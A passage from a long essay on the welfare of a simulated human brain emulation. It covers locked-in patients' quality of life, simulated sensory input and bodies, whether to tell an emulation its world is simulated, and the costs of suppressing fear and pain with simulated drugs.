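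Patients themselves are more positive. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a survey of 65 patients, 72% of whom said they were happy and 82% of whom were satisfied with their personal relationships. Only 7% wanted euthanasia, though 58% would not want to be resuscitated if their hearts stopped. But only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important, and 40% were dissatisfied with their social lives. Researchers surveyed another group of 39 patients in 2007 and again in 2013, and nearly three-quarters reported a stable or improved quality of life. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, a review by Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), also concludes that quality of life is better than carers and relatives tend to assume.

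People can answer these surveys only if they are alive, able to communicate and willing to discuss their lives, and a patient in despair may be none of these. If unhappy patients were less likely to reply, the true share who are happy could be well below 72%. The response rate therefore matters a great deal, but the account of the survey in *Residual Cognitive Capacities* does not give it. The six-year study could only include people who had survived six years. In *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019) interviewed 19 patients locked in by motor neurone disease about depression and hastened death, but they could not have interviewed anyone who could not signal at all.

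Patients can also rate their quality of life highly despite low mood. According to *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, many of the 39 patients in the follow-up reported mood disorders or feelings of depression, but this was not linked to their quality-of-life ratings. Patients may have changed their standards, which researchers call response shift. Someone who can no longer walk may come to care less about walking and more about their family. Such happiness is real, but it takes time to develop, so surveys of people who have been locked in for years cannot show what the first days were like.

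A disconnected emulation would start in a condition like those first days, without family at the bedside or any way to signal by moving its eyes. Most of the patients in the six-year study lived at home, but their answers still show that being unable to move does not always make life miserable. An emulation that could see, hear and communicate might adapt to having no working body if its neural connections could change.

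### Which sources an emulation would have

| Source of distress | In a disconnected emulation |
|---|---|
| Air hunger | Set by the programmer, through blood gases and lung signals |
| Hunger and thirst | Set by the programmer, through blood chemistry |
| Failed attempts to move | Present while awake; possibly milder if the limb nerves are silent |
| Not understanding what has happened | Present, unless the person remembers an explanation |
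| Fear of being forgotten, with no end in sight | Present |
| Boredom | Present if the emulation can form memories; otherwise probably brief |
| Loneliness | Probably present in long runs |
| Choking, surgical wounds, an uncomfortable bed | Absent unless someone simulates them |

Preventing air hunger should be the first precaution, because it can be severe within minutes and a programmer might cause it by setting a value that looks normal. It is also among the easiest kinds of distress to prevent. No similar setting controls the fear of being abandoned. That fear would come from the emulated person's memories and, if the operators really had forgotten the person, from a correct understanding of the situation.

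## Supplying simulated sensory input

A missing body causes much of the distress described so far, so the obvious remedy is to simulate one. The simulation could range from setting each nerve to its resting firing rate to building a virtual town with other people in it. Each level of input would relieve different kinds of distress, and badly made input could cause more.

### From resting nerves to a shared world

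| Input | Distress it could remove | Distress it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline firing | Spinning from unequal balance signals; unknown effects of silent nerves | Failed movement, confusion, boredom, loneliness |
| Random noise | Little more than baseline firing | The same, perhaps with more hallucinations |
| Recorded sensation | Some boredom; air hunger, if the recording includes breathing; confusion, if it includes an explanation | Failed movement; having no way to answer or ask |
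| Closed-loop input from a simple body | Failed movement; being unable to signal | Loneliness; confinement |
| A full virtual world with other people | Loneliness and most boredom | Dependence on the operators; grief for a former life |

Baseline firing would amount to a dark, quiet room. Noise is hardly an improvement, because unpatterned light seemed to trigger hallucinations in Doane's students.

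A repeating recording of lung signals might relieve air hunger in an emulation, provided the programmer also set a low carbon dioxide level. The paralysed volunteers in the 1990 air hunger study had no control over their ventilator, yet felt little air hunger while their carbon dioxide was low.

Recorded sound might help too. In Dennett's 1978 short story *Where Am I?*, a man panics when his brain loses radio contact with his body, and technicians later play Brahms directly into his auditory nerve. A recorded voice explaining what had happened would probably help more than music.

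Sandberg and Bostrom see a different advantage in recorded sensations: testers could give several versions of an emulation exactly the same input and compare the results. Unfortunately, the most convenient input for such a test is input the emulated person cannot influence.

Closed-loop input is simulated sensation that changes with what the emulation does. It is the first option in the table that would relieve the distress of failed movement, and it can begin with only part of a body. An emulation that could hear and move one finger would be in roughly the same position as Tunstall's patient, who could answer the anaesthetist with one hand.

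Social contact is harder to provide than scenery. Living people could visit the virtual world, but they could converse normally with the emulation only if it ran at about their speed. If it ran 1,000 times faster, a visitor's three-second pause would seem to last 50 minutes. Other emulations could keep up, but each would be another person who might suffer. Conversational software could also keep up, though it might relieve boredom better than loneliness.

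### Why a recording fails when the emulation reaches for a cup

Suppose the operators have a perfect recording of every nerve signal that reached a person's brain as they sat at a table, waited two seconds, then picked up a cup and drank. The operators play this recording to an emulation of the same person.

Eye movements would cause the first problem. People move their eyes about three times a second, and each movement shifts the image on the retina. The brain compensates for the shift using a copy of the command that moved the eyes. In the recording, the image shifts when the original person's eyes moved, whatever the emulation does. If the emulated person looked from the cup to the window, the image would stay the same, so the room would seem to move with their gaze, as an afterimage does. When the original person's eyes moved in the recording, the room would jump for no apparent reason.

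After one second, the emulated person tries to pick up the cup. The recording still supplies nerve signals from an arm resting on the table, so the person feels paralysed. A second later, the arm seems to rise by itself and grasp the cup. The recording would work only if the emulated person made the recorded movements at the same times.

In *Embodiment or Envatment?* (2010), the neuroscientist Diego Cosmelli and the philosopher Evan Thompson argue that artificial signals in the optic nerve would have to stay synchronised with the brain's own commands to move the eyes. They also cite research showing that the development of spinal reflexes depends on feedback from the animal's own muscle twitches, not just on the arrival of signals.

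A closed-loop simulator computes each new sensation from the latest motor signals, so it doesn't need the timing of the person's reaches in advance.

### Dennett's brain in a vat

The operators could try to keep using recordings by storing a separate one for every possible action. Dennett (1991), in *Consciousness Explained*, shows why this would be hopeless. He imagines scientists trying to convince a person whose brain is in a vat that they still have a body and a normal life. *Are you a Brain in a Vat* reproduces the scene, in which the scientists first make the person feel that they are lying on a beach, blind and paralysed, with music playing and sand pressing into their back. The scientists could do this with recordings. They then let the person wiggle a finger in the sand, and have to supply the right sensation for whatever the finger does.

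If the finger can move in ten noticeably different ways every tenth of a second, there are 10^10 possible sequences of movement in the first second and 10^20 in the first two, each with its own sensations. A closed-loop simulator would need only 10 updates for the first second and 20 for the first two, because it follows only the sequence the person chooses.

Dennett also thought that even the fastest computer could not compute the sensations in real time, and he concluded that nobody could carry out the deception in practice. This part of his argument is much weaker against an emulation. A living brain in a vat keeps running while a slow computer catches up, but operators can pause a brain model between steps until the simulator has finished, and the emulated person would not notice the gap. Sandberg and Bostrom note that if an emulation runs more slowly than a brain, its simulated world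 needs proportionally less computing power.

A simulated world that only has to be comfortable can leave out most of the detail that Dennett's scientists would need, because they also have to deceive their victim completely. In an online discussion of the book, *Dennett's "Consciousness Explained": Prelude*, one reader takes him to mean that nothing simpler than the universe could handle all the observations the person might make. That might be true of a world that had to survive every possible investigation.

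### Adequate and convincing simulations

Sandberg and Bostrom similarly distinguish between adequate and convincing simulations. A simulated body is adequate if it gives the emulation enough information, of the right kind, to function and act, and convincing if it feels almost exactly like the original. An adequate environment provides enough input to activate the brain model and let testers evaluate it. In a convincing environment, the emulated person would find it difficult or impossible to tell the simulated signals from those of the real world.

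In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that video game engines and virtual worlds such as Second Life were probably already adequate, although these supplied only sight and sound. They suspected that a human emulation would find them "confining or lacking in sensory stimulation", even if it could adapt. They thought a convincing environment might be necessary only when an emulation's long-term mental well-being was at stake.

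An environment is adequate in this sense if the emulation works, regardless of how the emulated person feels, so it could qualify without providing any sensation of breathing. To prevent distress, designers would have to consider each sense separately, because lacking a sense of smell would be a minor loss, while lacking any sensation of breathing might become unbearable within minutes.

A simulated world could be convincing without being accurate in every detail. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that people accept a 20% change in an object's length when they are not paying direct attention to it, and a 3% change when they are.

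They also estimated the computing power required, in TFLOPS, or trillions of calculations per second.

| Part of the simulation | 2008 estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Body with soft, colliding muscles | About 100 TFLOPS | A simulation of 30 arm muscles, scaled up to about 600 |
| Sight | 518 to 1,037 TFLOPS | Thirty complete, realistically lit images a second; probably too high |
| Hearing | Up to 16 TFLOPS | All audible air vibrations in a space two metres long, wide and high |
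| Balance | Tiny | Fluid movement and gravity in the inner ear |
| Convincing environment for all the senses | Several hundred TFLOPS | Overall estimate |

Sight probably needs less than the table's estimate, because the eye sees fine detail only at the centre of its view. The body estimate is also for an elaborate model, and a simpler one with 200 rigid bones has already run on an ordinary workstation.

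Hardware has become much faster since then. The fastest supercomputer the roadmap mentions ran at 1,700 TFLOPS, so a 500-TFLOPS environment would have used almost a third of its capacity. Zanichelli and colleagues put the supercomputer El Capitan at 1.74 million TFLOPS, and the same environment would use about 0.03% of that. By their figures, a single modern graphics chip can supply the 100 TFLOPS estimated for the body. These comparisons are rough because published speeds assume different levels of numerical precision.

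The brain model would need far more computing power than its simulated surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated a million TFLOPS for a human brain made of fairly simple spiking neurons, 2,000 times what a 500-TFLOPS environment would need. An operator who could run the brain could almost certainly supply the additional computing power for a body and a world.

Connecting the emulated brain to a simulated body would be harder than simulating the body. Zanichelli and colleagues describe increasingly capable software for simulating muscles and physical contact, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes an artificial neural network that learned to move a virtual rat's body. But that network learned to control that particular body, whereas an emulated brain would have habits learned in a different one.

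### Whether a vat has to be a body

Cosmelli and Thompson argue that anyone who tried to keep a brain working in a vat would end up building a substitute body. Active neurons need more blood, and the brain helps to control its own glucose supply by making the adrenal glands release cortisol and adrenaline. The vat would therefore have to respond to the brain and be partly under its control. The artificial sensory input would also have to change in response to the brain's commands to move.

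Much of this physiology is optional for an emulation, but keeping the blood chemistry constant could cause a problem. Cortisol normally acts on the brain to help regulate its own release. If an emulation under stress signalled for more cortisol and the level never changed, it might keep signalling. Constant resting values may therefore be safe only for a calm emulation, so a simulated body should let hormone levels respond to the brain's signals.

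Cosmelli and Thompson also argue that in a living animal, brain activity and the state of the body affect each other so closely that nobody can change one without changing the other. They suggest that the whole living organism, not the brain alone, may produce consciousness. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, argue that the minimum biological requirements for consciousness include a living body.

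If they are right, an emulation without a body might feel nothing, and giving it a body to prevent distress might make it able to suffer. But their theory may also rule out feeling in an emulation with a simulated body, because it requires a system that regulates a flow of matter and energy through itself, and a program only computes such a flow.

This is not a good enough reason to leave out the body. Brain and body are hard to separate in an animal, but that does not prove that experience requires both, and an emulation's operators could separate them by fixing the input values. Cosmelli and Thompson present their view as a default hypothesis and acknowledge that there is no clear way yet to distinguish what causes consciousness from what constitutes it. Withholding a body because of this theory would risk the emulated person's welfare.

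Linssen and Lemmens also think an uploaded person would need a body, but for a less demanding reason. They doubt that higher functions such as planning and judgement could work without sensation and movement, because the brain areas involved are closely connected. They add that the body need not be human-like.

### A generic body or a copy of the original

Zanichelli and colleagues describe both sides of this dispute. One side holds that a person's skills depend on their limb length, weight distribution and muscle properties. Hormones and other body chemistry also affect temperament and motivation. A generic body might therefore make learned skills useless and change how the person feels from day to day.

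The other side places identity in the brain's long-term memories and personality traits. People can lose limbs, retinas or the hearing organs in their inner ears, or have organs replaced, and remain themselves. The brain also has orderly maps of the senses and muscles, which engineers could use to connect a different body. On this view, a generic body would be enough if the emulation could adapt to it.

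Evidence cited for the first side also partly supports the second. In 1994 Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi asked people to reach for targets while holding a robot arm that pushed their hand off course. Their movements curved at first, straightened with practice, and curved the opposite way when the pushing stopped. Their brains had learned the mechanics of their own arms in detail, but could also learn new mechanics during an experiment.

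Hearing can adapt as well, though more slowly. The shape of the outer ear helps people judge whether a sound comes from above or below. In 1998 Hofman, Van Riswick and Van Opstal changed the shape of four adults' ears with moulds, which badly disrupted this ability. It returned over several weeks, and when the moulds came out, they could still judge the height of sounds with their original ears.

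These findings support giving a generic body to an emulation that can learn. The dispute is mainly about whether the emulation would still be the same person, and even a body too different to preserve identity can cause little distress. Copying everything could even be unkind, because it would reproduce conditions such as arthritis that few people would want to keep. But a cruder emulation with fixed connections could never relearn how to reach or locate a sound, so a close copy of the original body would matter much more for it, although its builders might be the least able to provide one.

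### How poor input could cause harm

Delayed feedback can change who seems to have caused a sensation. In 1999 Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert asked people to move a robot with one hand while a second robot copied the movement and stroked their other palm with foam. People found this less ticklish than a touch they did not control. The touch felt more ticklish as the experimenters increased the second robot's delay, up to 0.3 seconds. If an emulation's simulated touch lagged behind its movements by a similar amount, it might feel that someone else was touching it.

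For an entirely virtual body, operators can avoid delay by making the brain model wait for the body simulator at every step. A robot body is harder because the physical world cannot be paused. If an emulation ran 1,000 times faster than a brain and controlled a robot 45 kilometres away, light would take 0.3 milliseconds to travel there and back. The emulated person would experience this as a 0.3-second delay, in addition to the time the robot took to move.

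Many virtual reality users feel sick when the headset shows movement but the inner ear signals that the head is still. The balance organs seem to be necessary for this kind of sickness. In a 1991 experiment, Cheung, Howard and Money surrounded people with moving scenery, and those who had lost the function of both inner ears did not become sick.

Virtual reality headsets can cause motion sickness because users see movement that their inner ears don't detect. An emulation's balance signals would come from the simulator, so designers could make them match what it saw. But if a programmer connected a video game engine that supplied only sight and sound, and left the balance nerves at baseline activity, the emulated person would see themselves walk while feeling motionless, and might feel sick for as long as they kept walking.

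A body that looked right but did not breathe could be worse. In 2022 Betka and colleagues showed a virtual body to patients who were still breathless after COVID-19 pneumonia. The patients breathed more comfortably when the body brightened and dimmed in sync with their breathing than when it was out of sync. This suggests that the timing of breathing signals affects comfort, but the patients all had working lungs, so the study cannot show whether a visual breathing signal would help someone without lungs.

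An inaccurate simulated heartbeat could also be frightening. In 1988, Ehlers and colleagues played people false feedback that their hearts had suddenly sped up. Patients with panic disorder who believed it became more anxious than healthy people did. A simulated heart that raced because of a software error might have the same effect on an anxious emulation. A recorded heartbeat would avoid sudden changes, but it would not speed up when the emulated person ran upstairs.

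A simulated body's unfamiliar appearance may matter less than a mismatch in timing between what the emulation sees and what it feels. In Botvinick and Cohen's 1998 rubber hand experiment, people watched a brush stroke a rubber hand while another brush stroked their own hidden hand. When the strokes coincided, many felt that the rubber hand was theirs, but the illusion was much weaker when the strokes were not synchronised. In 2008, Petkova and Ehrsson used cameras and synchronised touch to make people feel that a mannequin's body was their own. When the experimenters moved a knife towards the mannequin's abdomen, the volunteers' skin conductance rose, as it does when people feel threatened. Designers with limited time should probably synchronise touch and movement with vision before they perfect the simulated body's face.

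Those illusions lasted only minutes, and the volunteers could always return to their own bodies. Clint Hallam, who received a transplanted hand in 1998, later said he felt mentally detached from it, and surgeons removed it in 2001. His body was also rejecting the hand after he stopped taking his medicine. Still, an emulated person might find a new body easy to use but dislike living in it, so they should have some say in what it is like. Sandberg and Bostrom expect new emulations to need time and effort to learn to use their bodies.

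### Whether to tell the emulation that its world is simulated

With a convincing simulation, but not a crude one, the operators could either explain to the emulated person that everything around them was simulated or allow them to believe they had woken up at home. A person who believed this would not fear being trapped in a computer, at least until they discovered the truth.

Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known argument that pleasant experiences are not enough. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines a machine that could give someone any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank and believed it was all real. Nozick thinks people would have good reasons to refuse, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they were, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

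Nozick's subject gives up an ordinary life to enter the machine, but an emulated person may have no ordinary life to keep. People's choices depend greatly on the alternative. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along and could now leave. Of those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay, compared with 46% of those told nothing about their real lives. The question was hypothetical, but the results suggest that many people would accept a simulated life over something much worse. They do not show that people would accept being deceived about it, because the students knew that the life was simulated when they chose.

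David Chalmers is more hopeful in *Reality+* (2022), arguing that virtual objects are real digital objects and that people can live meaningful lives in virtual worlds. If he is right, an emulated person who makes a friend or writes a book in a simulation has really done so. This view also answers part of Nozick's objection, because an emulation with closed-loop input would make choices, not just receive experiences.

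Operators could use Chalmers' argument to comfort the person honestly, but it is much less useful as a defence of deception. Someone who woke in a replica of their kitchen would believe that their family was in the next room and that their neighbours could see the lights. Those beliefs would be false even if the virtual objects in the kitchen were real.

Carers of people with dementia face a similar choice every day. A widow may ask where her husband is, grieve when someone tells her he is dead, forget, and ask again an hour later. In a survey that Ian James and colleagues published in 2006, more than 96% of care staff said they sometimes lied to residents, and many thought lying could be in the resident's interest. The psychologist Tom Kitwood, by contrast, listed deception among the ways carers undermine a person with dementia. In 2016 an inquiry by the Mental Health Foundation, a British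 charity, advised carers to start as close to the whole truth as they could without causing unnecessary distress, and to lie only as a last resort.

The case for comforting falsehoods is strongest when the truth distresses a person every time they hear it and they cannot remember it afterward. An emulation that could not form new memories might be in that position, and explaining its situation every few minutes could give it the same shock hundreds of times. Operators could first try a brief, calm explanation that left out the frightening details and see whether it helped. If every honest explanation caused terror, a comforting falsehood might be justified for a short run, but being able to comfort the emulation this way would be a poor reason to extend the run.

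Unlike an emulation that could not remember, one with memory could get used to the truth that its surroundings were simulated. If it were lied to, it would have many chances to find out, for example when its phone reached nobody it knew. The discovery would damage its trust in the only people who could help it. Until then, it could not ask them to change or stop the simulation, because it would not know that the simulation existed.

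Honesty therefore seems the right default for an emulation that can form memories. Before the scan, the operators could ask the person how they would like to hear the news and in whose voice. They could also start the emulation in a pleasant but obviously artificial room. An exact copy of the person's home would encourage a false belief before anyone had spoken, though it might seem kinder.

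## Suppressing panic and distress directly

A simulated body would remove many causes of distress, but it might not be ready for a first test. It also would not stop someone from panicking when they learned they were an emulation. Operators could also change the brain model itself so that the same situation frightened the person less. Doctors already do something similar with drugs and, occasionally, surgery. Their experience suggests that this can reduce distress, but that it usually has other effects too.

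### Where a programmer could intervene

A simulated drug is the option closest to ordinary medicine. Benzodiazepines, the family of sedatives that includes Valium, attach to receptors for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical, and make those receptors respond more strongly to it. To simulate one, a programmer would need to know what fraction of the receptors it occupies:

fraction occupied = C / (C + K)

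Here C is the drug's concentration, and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of the receptors. At three times K, it would occupy three-quarters of them. A real drug reaches receptors throughout the brain and body, but a programmer could choose a different fraction for each brain region. A simpler model might have no receptors, and then the programmer could imitate the drug only by strengthening inhibitory connections.

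Silencing a circuit by stopping its neurons from firing would be more drastic, and would resemble a reversible brain injury. Many neurons fire even when nothing is happening, so the regions they connect to would lose input that never stops in a healthy brain. Holding the neurons at their resting rate might disturb the rest of the brain less. It is also unclear which circuit to silence. *Fear Circuits in Panic Disorder* lists the amygdala, the insula, the hippocampus, the thalamus, the prefrontal cortex and two small brainstem regions that release serotonin and noradrenaline. Some of these help to restrain fear, so silencing the wrong one could make panic worse.

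The evidence for holding stress hormones constant is discouraging, although the approach sounds gentler. In a stressed person, the hypothalamus releases corticotropin-releasing hormone (CRH), which leads the adrenal glands to produce cortisol. In *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety* (2016), the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine report that drugs that block CRH receptors make animals less defensive but have had minimal clinical effect in people. Keeping cortisol low might even increase fear, because Soravia and colleagues found in 2006 that a dose of cortisol reduced fear in people with phobias. Adrenaline acts mainly on the body, for example by speeding up the heart, and a disconnected emulation has no body.

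The most ambitious option would leave a sensation in place and remove only its unpleasantness. The emulated person would still notice an urge to breathe but would not mind it. To do this, a programmer would need to know which brain activity makes a sensation unpleasant, and neuroscientists do not know this in enough detail.

### Virtual painkillers

Sandberg has suggested giving emulated laboratory animals virtual painkillers. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he says they might be "way better than real painkillers", because a programmer could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. He also says in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that researchers could leave pain systems out of the simulation.

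Morphine relieves pain, but it also slows breathing, causes constipation and can lead to addiction. Leaving out pain signals should have none of these effects. People born without a working version of one sodium channel in their pain nerves show that this is biologically possible. In 2006 Cox and colleagues described six such people from three families in northern Pakistan. None had ever felt pain, but they could feel touch, warmth and cold.

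Virtual painkillers of this kind would do little for a disconnected human emulation. If the programmer has already set its pain nerves to zero, there are no pain signals to leave out. Air hunger and the fear of being forgotten would remain, because neither depends on those nerves. The Ars Technica article points out that Sandberg's suggestion assumes pain is an animal's only source of suffering. His painkillers would be more useful once the emulation had a simulated body, because a software fault in that body could cause it pain.

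### Panic without an amygdala

The amygdala is the obvious circuit to silence because it is known as the seat of fearful feelings. *Putting the "mental" back in "mental disorders"* traces that reputation to the way scientists described their research. They had studied the amygdala's role in animals' defensive behaviour, but often talked about "fear" in the everyday sense, and the public took them literally.

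A patient known as SM seemed to confirm this idea. Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition, had destroyed her amygdala on both sides, and she had not felt terror since adolescence. Snakes, horror films, a haunted house and a hold-up at knifepoint did not frighten her.

Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues (2013), in *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, tested whether SM would also be fearless when the threat came from inside her body. She and two other women with the same disease each took a deep breath of gas containing 35% carbon dioxide, which can cause a panic attack lasting about 30 to 60 seconds. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible* (2013) reports that all three panicked. They gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to tear off their masks. SM cried for help. The women later described the feeling as panic and said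 it was completely new to them.

Only three of 12 healthy volunteers panicked, which suggests that an intact amygdala may normally restrain this kind of panic. The evidence is weak because there were only three patients, two of them identical twins. An exact test gives a probability of about 4% that chance alone would put all three among the six people who panicked. Taugher, Dlouhy and colleagues (2020) tested whether the amygdala restrains panic by damaging it in mice. In *The amygdala differentially regulates defensive behaviors evoked by CO2*, they report that the amygdala does not affect every defensive behaviour in the same way.

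Many of the healthy volunteers began to sweat and their hearts sped up as they waited for the gas, but the patients felt no fear until they inhaled it.

In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016) later injected the twins with isoproterenol, a drug that acts on the heart and lungs much as adrenaline does. Both became anxious, but only one had a panic attack. She rated her breathlessness 10 out of 10, while her sister felt none. All 15 healthy women who received the same dose felt breathless, and four panicked. Breathlessness may therefore matter more than the amygdala for this kind of panic, but a comparison between two sisters cannot establish that.

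Silencing an emulation's amygdala would not reliably prevent panic from a bad carbon dioxide setting, and might even make it more likely. It could reduce the dread of something about to happen. But the patients' brains may have adapted over many years without a working amygdala, so an emulation whose amygdala suddenly stopped working might react differently.

### Stopping the response without stopping the fear

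A programmer who prevented the racing heart and escape attempts of panic might still leave the person terrified. LeDoux and Pine's "two-system" account offers one explanation. They argue that circuits mostly below the cortex, including the amygdala, detect threats and produce the bodily response, largely without awareness. The feeling of fear arises in the cortex, in the same networks that make people aware of emotionally neutral things. The threat circuits contribute to the feeling indirectly, for example by arousing the brain and body.

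LeDoux and Pine draw part of their evidence from people who respond to threats they do not consciously see. When researchers flash a threatening picture too briefly for someone to notice it, the amygdala becomes more active and the body reacts, but the person reports no fear. The same happens in some people with blindsight, who have lost conscious vision in part of their visual field. LeDoux and Pine also think their account explains why so many new anxiety drugs have disappointed. Researchers usually test these drugs by checking whether rodents spend more time in bright, open places, but a drug can have that effect without making a person feel less afraid.

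Fanselow and Pennington (2018), in *A return to the psychiatric dark ages with a two-system framework*, defend the older view that one central system generates both the feeling of fear and the bodily and behavioural responses. They think this system includes more than the amygdala. The feeling may need a stronger signal than the bodily response does, which would explain why people can react to a picture they have not noticed. If the two were independent, fear should sometimes occur without any bodily or behavioural response, but Fanselow and Pennington know of no such case. They add that researchers have successfully used animals' defensive behaviour to predict which drugs will reduce human fear.

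The carbon dioxide study does not settle the matter. LeDoux and Pine cite it as evidence that people can feel fear without an amygdala. Fanselow and Pennington reply that the patients also gasped and struggled, so they kept both the feeling and the response. They attribute the panic to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region they associate with very close threats. *Affect before diagnosis*, a 2026 paper on emotion and psychiatry, still treats the origin of emotional feelings as an open question.

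Both sides would expect fear to survive if a programmer blocked only the outward response. Fanselow and Pennington describe experiments in which damage to the hypothalamus disrupted animals' bodily reactions to threat but did not stop them from freezing, while damage to the periaqueductal grey did the reverse. So either response can be removed without switching off the system that produces both. The paralysed anaesthetists described earlier could not run or struggle, but many were still anxious.

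The two sides disagree about what would happen if the programmer silenced the whole threat system. Fanselow and Pennington's view implies that this should also remove the feeling of fear. LeDoux and Pine's view implies that the person might feel less aroused but could still be afraid. LeDoux and Pine regard some fears, such as the fear of death or of a meaningless life, as products of thought. An emulated person's fear that the company had gone bankrupt would be similar.

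According to Psychiatric News' *Neuroscientists Propose New Model for Understanding Fear, Anxiety*, the two-system account implies in practice that medication may help with behaviour and bodily symptoms, while conscious feelings may need psychotherapy. An emulation could have psychotherapy only if it could hear and answer. Until it could, its operators would be unwise to treat low amygdala activity as proof that the person was calm.

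### Opioids and sedatives

Opioids can reduce air hunger, at least in the laboratory. In 2011 Banzett and other researchers restricted the breathing of six healthy volunteers and raised their carbon dioxide until they rated their discomfort at 60% of the maximum. After a moderate dose of morphine, the same carbon dioxide level caused a median of 65% less discomfort. A placebo had no effect. When the volunteers could breathe freely, morphine also reduced the amount of air they breathed by 28%, but those who breathed less did not consistently get more relief. Morphine may therefore relieve air hunger in other ways besides weakening the brainstem's drive to breathe.

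It may also be possible to make breathlessness less unpleasant without reducing its intensity. In 2017 Hayen and colleagues gave healthy volunteers remifentanil, a fast-acting opioid, while they breathed against resistance. With the drug, the volunteers rated their breathlessness as less unpleasant but not as less intense.

Results in patients are less encouraging. In a trial published in 2022, 156 people with chronic lung disease took either a placebo or morphine, at 8 or 16 milligrams a day, for a week. Neither dose significantly reduced their worst breathlessness. These were low oral doses for a chronic illness, so the laboratory studies may be a better guide to an emulation with a sudden, severe urge to breathe. A simulated opioid could be a useful precaution if the operators were unsure about the carbon dioxide level, but correcting the level would be safer.

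Sedatives prevent some panic attacks. In a large trial that Ballenger and colleagues published in 1988, half of the patients taking the benzodiazepine alprazolam had no panic attacks by the fourth week, compared with 28% of those taking a placebo. A 2016 Cochrane review, however, found no evidence that benzodiazepines relieve breathlessness in people with advanced cancer or chronic lung disease. A sedated emulation might therefore still feel unable to breathe, unless the dose made it unconscious.

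The twins from the carbon dioxide study also show why bold behaviour is poor evidence that someone will not panic. *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test* compared them with 17 healthy women on a test that requires people to weigh a reward against a threat. The twins behaved less anxiously than the healthy women, which is similar to the effect of benzodiazepines on this test. Yet both twins had panicked when they inhaled carbon dioxide.

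### Pain that does not trouble the patient

Pain asymbolia is the nearest known condition to feeling pain without suffering from it. In 1988 Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda described six patients who developed it after brain damage that included the insula, a fold of cortex involved in sensing the body. The patients could tell that a stimulus was painful, but they did not pull away or react with normal distress, and some smiled or laughed.

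Patients with asymbolia had lost more than the unpleasantness of pain, so the condition is an imperfect model for a programmer who wants to keep the sensation and remove only the suffering. The patients also didn't react to threatening gestures, and most ignored spoken threats. The philosopher Colin Klein argued in 2015 that people with asymbolia no longer care about their bodies in the usual way, so pain that warns of damage doesn't matter to them. If he is right, copying the condition would change how the emulated person felt about their body in general. That might be tolerable while they had no body, but it would be dangerous once they were given a robot one.

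It is also unclear which changes to the brain would reproduce the condition. In 2016 Feinstein and other researchers described a patient who still found pain unpleasant despite extensive damage to the insula, the amygdala and the anterior cingulate cortex, another region associated with the unpleasantness of pain. Silencing the same regions in an emulation could therefore fail to remove that unpleasantness.

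*Threat Response System* extends the two-system account to pain. It argues that the conscious experience bothers people with chronic pain much more than the sensation itself, and that this may be why painkillers aimed mostly at regions below the cortex work poorly. An effective treatment might have to act on the cortex, where a programmer would be more likely to disturb thought and personality.

### What suppression could cost

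| Intervention | What it might reduce | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated opioid | Air hunger and pain | Could hide a dangerous setting; effect may fade with long use |
| Simulated benzodiazepine | Panic and general anxiety | Drowsiness; poor memory of what happens under the drug |
| Silenced amygdala | Dread and fear of outside threats | Panic from carbon dioxide remains; poor judgement of danger |
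| Constant stress hormones | Probably little | May disturb the brain's control of its own hormones |
| Changes modelled on pain asymbolia | Suffering caused by pain | Indifference to the body; may not work |

A treatment that reduces fear may also weaken other emotions. Goodwin and colleagues (2017) surveyed 669 people taking antidepressants for depression, and 46% reported emotional blunting. Depression can itself cause blunting, so the drugs may not be responsible for all of it. LeDoux and Pine ask whether anxiety drugs work partly by dulling emotion in general, or by impairing attention and memory. They doubt that the brain has a single place where a drug could remove fear and nothing else. For an emulation, blunting could cancel out some of the benefit of a better environment, because the person might no longer enjoy music or company.

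Suppressing fear can also impair judgement. In 1999 Bechara and colleagues asked people to choose cards from four decks, two of which paid well at first but lost money in the long run. Healthy people learned to avoid the losing decks, but five people with damage to both amygdalae did not. An emulation that had no fear might agree to a risky experiment or give away legal rights without recognising the danger.

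Pain and fear are also warnings. The children in Cox's study had injured their lips or tongues by biting them, and some had broken bones without noticing. Cox had first heard of a boy in the area who walked on burning coals for street audiences. The boy died shortly before his fourteenth birthday, after jumping off a roof. *The risks of unconcern* makes the more general point that unusually low sensitivity to threat can lead to harm.

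Even when an emulation has no body to injure, its distress could be the first sign of a fault. For example, a feeling of being unable to breathe might be the only evidence that someone had entered the wrong carbon dioxide value. If operators had already given the person simulated morphine, they might never complain, and the wrong value could go on affecting their neurons. Operators should therefore check the input values before they suppress distress, and keep checking them afterwards.

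Some of these treatments also affect memory. Benzodiazepines interfere with forming new memories, which is useful before surgery but would be a problem if operators were trying to explain to an emulated person where they were, because the person might seem to understand and then forget. Other drugs can weaken emotional memories. In 1994 Cahill and colleagues gave people propranolol, which blocks some of the effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline, before telling them either an upsetting story or a neutral one. The drug impaired memory of the upsetting story but not of the neutral one. A similar effect could spare an emulation some lasting trauma from a bad start, but it would also leave a gap in what the emulation knew about its own life.

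Long-term suppression could change who the emulated person is. In the dispute about generic bodies, one side holds that identity lies in the brain's memories and personality traits. On that view, an unfamiliar body matters little, but an intervention that makes a cautious person reckless should be a concern. Not every such change is bad, since many people with severe anxiety would be glad to lose it and may feel more like themselves without it.

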